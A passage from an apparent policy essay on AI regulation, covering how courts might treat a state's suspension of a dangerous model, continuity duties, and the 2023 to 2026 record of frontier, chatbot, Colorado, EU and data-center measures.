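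However, the US Supreme Court upheld the federal TikTok law under intermediate scrutiny in 2025. A state that wanted to suspend an AI model would therefore have some chance of winning in court, even if the court treated the model's answers as speech. The state's best evidence would be the failed test, which could show exactly what the model had helped somebody do.

Under Montana's act, the state might have to justify the rule whether or not the model's answers were speech. Protecting the water supply would almost certainly be a compelling interest, but it would be harder to show that no milder rule would work. In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault consider it an infringement if a startup must clear "a vague licensing or approval process" before deploying software just because it uses advanced AI. A precise test for one dangerous ability would be easier to defend than a general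 licensing requirement.

The developer could suggest milder measures, such as running its own tests on the model and publishing the results, or facing penalties if somebody misused the model. The state could answer that penalties come too late to prevent an attack. A filter that stopped 99% of dangerous requests would be harder to dismiss, because a suspension would prevent only the remaining 1%. Still, 100 out of 10,000 dangerous requests would get through, and the state could argue that one successful attack was too many. The court would need evidence of how much damage those 100 requests could do.

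A suspension that applied only to Montanans might also achieve very little, because hackers in Texas could still use the model to attack a water utility in Montana. Courts reviewing an ordinary business regulation usually accept a partial solution, but under a test of demonstrable necessity, the developer could argue that a measure with so little effect cannot be necessary. The argument would be even stronger if people could download the model's weights.

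Montana's legal standard might also permit the safety test but forbid the suspension. Testing before release takes nothing from existing users and leaves the developer free to fix the model. A suspension does more harm, so the state might have to try the filter first. But companies may ignore mild conditions that officials cannot enforce, as they did with New York's electric wires.

If the state regulated the developer as a utility, it could make the test a condition of the developer's license. The developer could recover the cost from customers, and the regulator would already have the power to demand information. The state would not have to meet any special burden before imposing the test.

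The suspension would be harder, because a regulator responsible for continuous service would have to consider what customers would do without the model. Suppose they send it 10 million requests an hour at peak times, and rivals have spare capacity for only 6 million. A suspension would then leave 4 million requests an hour unanswered at those times. The regulator could give priority to hospitals and emergency services, or wait until rivals had added capacity. Waiting would protect service but leave the dangerous model running.

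The law could avoid this conflict with an explicit exception for safety. The duty of continuity would then stop a company from abandoning its customers to save money, but would not stop a regulator from suspending a dangerous model. Legislators would need to write the exception before an emergency, while nobody yet knows which company would be affected.

If people had a civil right to AI, the state would also have to consider what they could use while a model was suspended. It could probably suspend a model without violating the right if other good ones were available. If the model were the only free service in a poor rural area, the state might have to provide a replacement, such as vouchers for a paid service or more staff in public offices.

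### Duties that would make suspension easier

A law that creates substitutes for an AI system reduces people's dependence on it. The plan that Montana's legislators dropped would have done this. A water company that had practiced running its pumps by hand could lose its AI system with less danger to the public. Officials could then argue in court that a suspension was narrowly tailored, since it would do little harm to anyone except the developer.

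Many continuity plans protect against the failure of a building or a power supply by running the same software in a second data center. A backup of this kind does not help if the government suspends the software itself. The original Montana bill avoided this problem by requiring operators to be able to continue "without the use of the artificial intelligence system".

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has imposed a related duty on banks and other financial firms, which must plan how they would leave a technology supplier that supports a critical function. The law was written for failures and poor service, but a bank that could switch suppliers after a failure could also switch after a safety order suspended an AI model, provided the new supplier's products did not run on that model.

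Electricity grid operators normally keep enough power in reserve to cover the sudden loss of the largest power station. To address the problem of limited capacity, an AI regulator could similarly require suppliers of critical services to keep enough spare computing power to replace the most widely used model. In the example above, rivals would need capacity for another 4 million requests an hour. Somebody would have to pay for computers that stood idle much of the time, and the replacement models would have to be good enough for the work.

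Other duties would help the users who find switching hardest. The law could require suppliers to let customers take their stored data with them, and require hospitals to test a second model before they need it. A clinic might also work without AI one day a year. If its staff could not find a patient's records or check a prescription that day, they would have time to fix the problem before a regulator ordered a suspension.

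## The legislative record from 2023 to 2026

Legislatures passed more safety rules for AI as more people came to use it. ChatGPT use among American adults more than doubled between 2023 and 2026. In 2023, neither the European Union nor any US state had a law setting safety duties for developers of frontier models. By December 2026, the EU, California, New York and Illinois all had one. This contradicts a simple version of the main hypothesis, that growing use leads to fewer rules. But the new laws mostly leave existing services running, and several lost their harshest provisions before they passed.

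The table lists major steps toward and away from regulation and shows where each falls on the ladder of restrictions. It leaves out many smaller state laws on subjects such as deepfakes.

| Date | Step | Direction | Place on the ladder | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct. 2023 | President Biden orders developers of the largest models to report safety tests | Tighter | Condition on supply | Revoked in January 2025 |
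| May 2024 | Colorado passes a law on AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing | Tighter | Condition on supply | Replaced before it took effect |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes its AI Act | Tighter | Conditions; bans on some uses | Partly in force |
| Sept. 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | Looser | Conditions, including an off switch | Dead |
| Sept. 2025 | California adopts SB 53 for frontier developers | Tighter | Condition on supply | In force |
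| Oct. 2025 | California adopts SB 243 on companion chatbots | Tighter | Conditions, some only for minors | In force |
| Oct. 2025 | California's governor vetoes AB 1064 | Looser | Limit on minors' access | Dead |
| Dec. 2025 | President Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Looser | Targets conditions on supply | In effect, but cannot repeal state laws |
| Dec. 2025 | New York adopts the RAISE Act for frontier developers | Tighter | Condition on supply | Starts January 1, 2027 |
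| April 2026 | Maine's governor vetoes a pause on large data centers | Looser | Freeze on construction | Dead |
| May 2026 | Colorado replaces its 2024 law with a narrower one | Looser | Condition on supply | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| May 2026 | The EU delays rules for high-risk AI and adds bans | Mixed | Conditions; limits on uses | New dates in 2027 and 2028 |
| June 2026 | Two members of Congress draft a bill to override some state laws | Mixed | Conditions on supply | Not enacted |
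| July 2026 | Illinois requires audits of large developers | Tighter | Condition on supply | Signed |
| July 2026 | New York pauses new large data centers | Tighter | Freeze on construction | In force for up to a year |

None of these measures withdrew a model from the public or stopped developers from training new ones. The only freezes applied to buildings.

### Frontier laws lose their strongest duties

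California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was the strictest. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut a model down completely, and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models for their size and cost, even when they did only basic tasks, and ignored whether a system was making critical decisions. His argument for regulating AI by its use is closer to the rival hypothesis than to the main one.

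A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also sponsored by State Senator Scott Wiener. The law requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns, but does not require them to build an off switch.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. Developers must still publish their safety plans and report incidents. AI Law Tracker lists January 1, 2027, as the date these requirements take effect.

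Illinois then added yearly independent audits, which large developers must pay for. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026). The act also requires these developers to disclose risks.

Montana had also dropped a shutdown duty from its right-to-compute bill. In all three states, the provisions that could have stopped a model disappeared while milder duties survived. The narrow form of the main hypothesis predicts this pattern, but users' dependence is a doubtful explanation. Neither provision would by itself have interrupted a service that people already used, so developers had much more to lose than users.

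The conditions on supplying AI became stricter over time. In 2025, California only required developers to describe their own safety work, but by summer 2026 Illinois required an outside party to check it. If dependence on AI were already making such conditions harder to pass, the later law would more likely have been weaker.

### Chatbots and minors

Legislators have been more willing to protect children. California adopted SB 243 in October 2025, after families sued chatbot companies over teenagers' suicides. The law requires companies that offer companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know are minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Idaho's chatbot law shows that such rules can also pass in a conservative state.

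On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have prohibited companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared that the bill could amount to a total ban for minors. He argued that teenagers had to learn to use AI safely, and that keeping it from them would not prepare them for a future where AI was everywhere.

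This veto is the clearest example in the record of a politician using the expected need for AI to reject a limit on access. Newsom did not claim that teenagers already needed companion chatbots in 2025. Technology companies had also lobbied against the bill, so his stated reason may not have been the decisive one. The limit was not commercially impossible, since Character.AI, a leading maker of companion chatbots, announced within weeks of the veto that it would stop open-ended chats for users under 18.

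Australia, by contrast, barred children under 16 from much larger social media services. Its politicians had watched those services for more than a decade, and many parents had come to see them as harmful. Many people say that a teenager needs AI to find a job, which few would say of Instagram.

### Colorado rewrites its law

Colorado's 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating when it helped decide who got a job, a loan or a home. Companies that used such systems would have had to run risk management programs and assess the systems every year. Legislators delayed the law to June 2026 and then replaced it with SB 26-189 on May 14, 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

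Colorado's new law requires a company to tell people when it uses AI in an important decision about them (葉, 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*). If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain it and the part AI played, and they can ask for a human to review it. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 companies get 60 days to correct most violations before enforcement.

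Suppose a bank's AI rejects a baker's loan application because of a debt she has already repaid. Under Colorado's amended AI law, the bank must show her the data behind the decision and give her a way to correct it (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The original law would also have required the bank to look for patterns of discrimination before anyone complained. The two laws might serve the baker equally well, but the amended one gives less protection to applicants who never suspect discrimination.

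Observers disagree about how much Colorado gave up. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its results. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the new law narrower but still significant for the systems it covers. Much depends on details the attorney general was still working out in the autumn, such as how strongly an AI system must influence a decision before the law applies. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended because of a lawsuit by the AI company xAI.

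### The EU postpones its high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, including some that help run power and water networks, select job applicants or decide who receives public benefits. This fits the rival hypothesis, but the EU postponed these rules. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains the changes that the Parliament and the member states' governments adopted on May 29, 2026.

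| Rules | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and critical infrastructure | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

One reason was that the official technical standards were not ready. Companies that follow these standards can presume that they comply with the act. The European Commission requested them in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first one only in October 2026. The other arguments were economic. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, quotes the language of "simplification", "burden reduction" and European competitiveness, and complains that the EU mostly bought itself time without fixing the act.

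The EU kept some rules and tightened others. The act's duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, had applied since August 2025, and the EU could enforce them from August 2026. The amendment expanded restrictions on harmful uses such as intimate deepfakes made without consent and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The added bans took effect on December 2, 2026.

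Even so, the delay could make the high-risk rules harder to apply later. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their makers change the design significantly. If a water utility installs an AI control system in 2027, it may run the system for years without meeting the new duties, while its engineers come to rely on it. The weak rule would then lead to dependence, as may have happened with the internet.

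### Attempts to override the states

Because Congress has passed no general AI safety law, opponents of state laws have tried to get the federal government to override them, which lawyers call pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1. Supporters tried again with the annual defense bill that autumn, but failed.

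President Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025. It created a task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws. He said the order was needed to win a race with other countries and avoid fifty different sets of rules. It also called for a federal law to override state ones. But even at its most hostile to state regulation, the administration said the federal law should spare two of the most popular kinds of state rules, those on child safety and most of those on data centers.

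An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that no federal agency can do so either, and has contested every move toward pre-emption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress can override state laws, and courts can strike down those that violate the Constitution.

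In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise. Their draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). In return, the leading developers would undergo audits twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

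Pre-emption is hard to classify as weaker or stronger regulation. Over three years, this draft would require six federal audits of a frontier developer, while Illinois alone would require three. But it would prevent the states, which have written most of the safety rules so far, from responding to any new danger that appeared during those years.

### A freeze on buildings

Restrictions on data centers came closest to a freeze. In April 2026, Maine's legislature approved an 18-month pause on facilities using more than 20 megawatts. The governor vetoed it because legislators refused to exempt one redevelopment project in the town of Jay, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Maine still abolished tax incentives for data centers.

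New York went further in June, when its legislature passed a 12-month freeze on data center permits (Dalban, 2026, *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*). Before acting on the bill, Governor Hochul issued her own order on July 14, pausing new data centers that need more than 50 megawatts for up to a year (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). The bill was still awaiting her decision in early September (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*).

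Hochul defended the statewide data center moratorium by saying that progress should not come with higher utility bills, depleted water supplies or noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). Her reasons had little to do with the safety of AI models, and she was also promoting the use of AI within the state government. The two positions are easy to combine because New Yorkers can keep using chatbots that run in Virginia or Texas.

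On November 3, voters in 41 local contests decided on data centers, and took the more restrictive side in 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, gives the details, which are less dramatic than the total:

- In 20 contests, voters approved a full ban, a partial ban or a six-month pause.
- In nine, the vote was only advisory.
- In the other 11, voters tightened conditions or refused to approve particular sites or plans.

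Votes on data centers happen mostly where a developer wants to build and opponents have organized, so these towns are not representative of the country. Ohio alone had 21 of the contests. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that people's use of AI protects the whole industry from restriction. A town that refuses a data center avoids the noise and the demand for power, and its residents keep the AI services they already use as long as other towns keep building. If most states followed New York, however, computing power could become scarce and AI services more expensive, a tradeoff voters have not yet faced.

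### The reasons politicians gave

If dependence were a major obstacle, opponents of AI laws would probably have argued often that people could not manage without the technology. The next table compares the most prominent public arguments over two measures that passed and two that governments later weakened.

| Measure | Arguments for it | Arguments against it, or for weakening it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Openness about catastrophic risks; inaction by Congress | Innovation; burdens on developers; preference for one national rule |
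| RAISE Act, New York | The same, plus a common standard with California | Innovation and jobs; competition with China; preference for one national rule |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Discrimination in important decisions | Innovation; cost to businesses; conflicting state laws |
| The EU's high-risk rules | Safety and fundamental rights | Missing standards; cost to businesses; competitiveness |

Innovation or competitiveness was a leading argument against all four measures, and federal authority was a leading argument against all three American ones. Cost was prominent in at least three cases, and China was prominent in one. Users' reliance on AI was not a leading argument against any of the measures.

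This comparison covers a small number of public statements on measures chosen for their importance. Hearings produce hundreds of pages of testimony, in which a hospital or bank may well have warned a committee that it needed a particular system. An appeal to competitiveness can also be partly an appeal to dependence. When a manufacturer says that a rule would make it less competitive, it may mean that it can no longer keep up with its rivals without AI.

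Supporters did not rely much on the rival hypothesis either. They spoke more about catastrophe, discrimination and harm to children than about what would happen if an essential service failed. Colorado and the EU came closest to relying on it, by regulating AI more strictly where it makes decisions about people's livelihoods or controls vital systems.

### The November elections and the calls for global rules

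Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms. Chow (2026) concludes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centers helped shape key races. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown made data centers a central issue and called the Republican senator he defeated "the face of data centers", according to Trapnell (2026) in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. In South Carolina, the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, had $4.8 million in support from groups linked to Leading the Future but lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

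But Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main issue. The industry's losses may mostly reflect a bad year for Republicans. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by either the industry's network or its pro-safety rival lost. A Democratic primary in New York that June is equally hard to interpret. Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, lost after Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

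The elections could matter more in the states, where Democrats gained a net 262 legislative seats, according to Bonatesta's early count. They won both chambers in New Hampshire, whose House had passed a right-to-compute bill in March. Democratic voters favor AI regulation more than Republican voters do, so the new legislatures may pass more of it in 2027.

Investors seem to have expected this. Smith reports a $2.5 trillion sell-off of technology shares in the days after the elections, although Reuters also attributed the fall to doubts about financing and returns. If investors were partly responding to the elections, the prospect of slower construction was enough to cause large losses before any legislator had voted. Opponents of a freeze on training could cite those losses.

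International rules were still only proposals. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web points out that the call sets no common risk limits and that the United States and China did not sign. A freeze like the one Barnett describes would require both countries to take part.

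### More laws, but perhaps less room

Legislators can pass more AI safety laws even as they become less willing to accept severe ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every rule has a severity from 1 (a simple report) to 10 (a general shutdown). In one year, legislators consider 20 bills, would accept nothing above 7, and pass two, with severities of 2 and 7. Three years later, people depend on AI more, so legislators would accept nothing above 4. But they are also more worried, so they consider 100 bills and pass ten. That is five times as many laws as before, but the earlier law with a severity of 7 could no longer pass.

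Unlike this example, the actual record does not begin with a severe law. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, used an open letter to ask developers to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to ask governments to step in if developers refused. No government did, although most Americans had not yet used ChatGPT. Legislatures were thus unwilling to impose a pause even before many people depended on AI, so their unwillingness in 2026 does not by itself show that dependence has reduced their options.

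Four years of laws also cannot isolate the effect of dependence on AI, because AI's capabilities, investment in it and the politics of Washington all changed over the same period. Comparing states at a single moment avoids part of this problem, but California has many AI users and is also home to most of the leading American developers, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

For a better test, researchers could take every AI bill introduced since 2023 and record, for each provision, whether it would interrupt a service, how many people used that service, what substitutes they had, and whether the provision survived until the final vote. If dependence matters, legislators would be expected to cut provisions that interrupt services more often than equally expensive ones that do not, and the difference should grow as more people come to rely on AI. Fear of new models and rivalry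 with China would affect both kinds of provision, so these factors would be less likely to distort the result.
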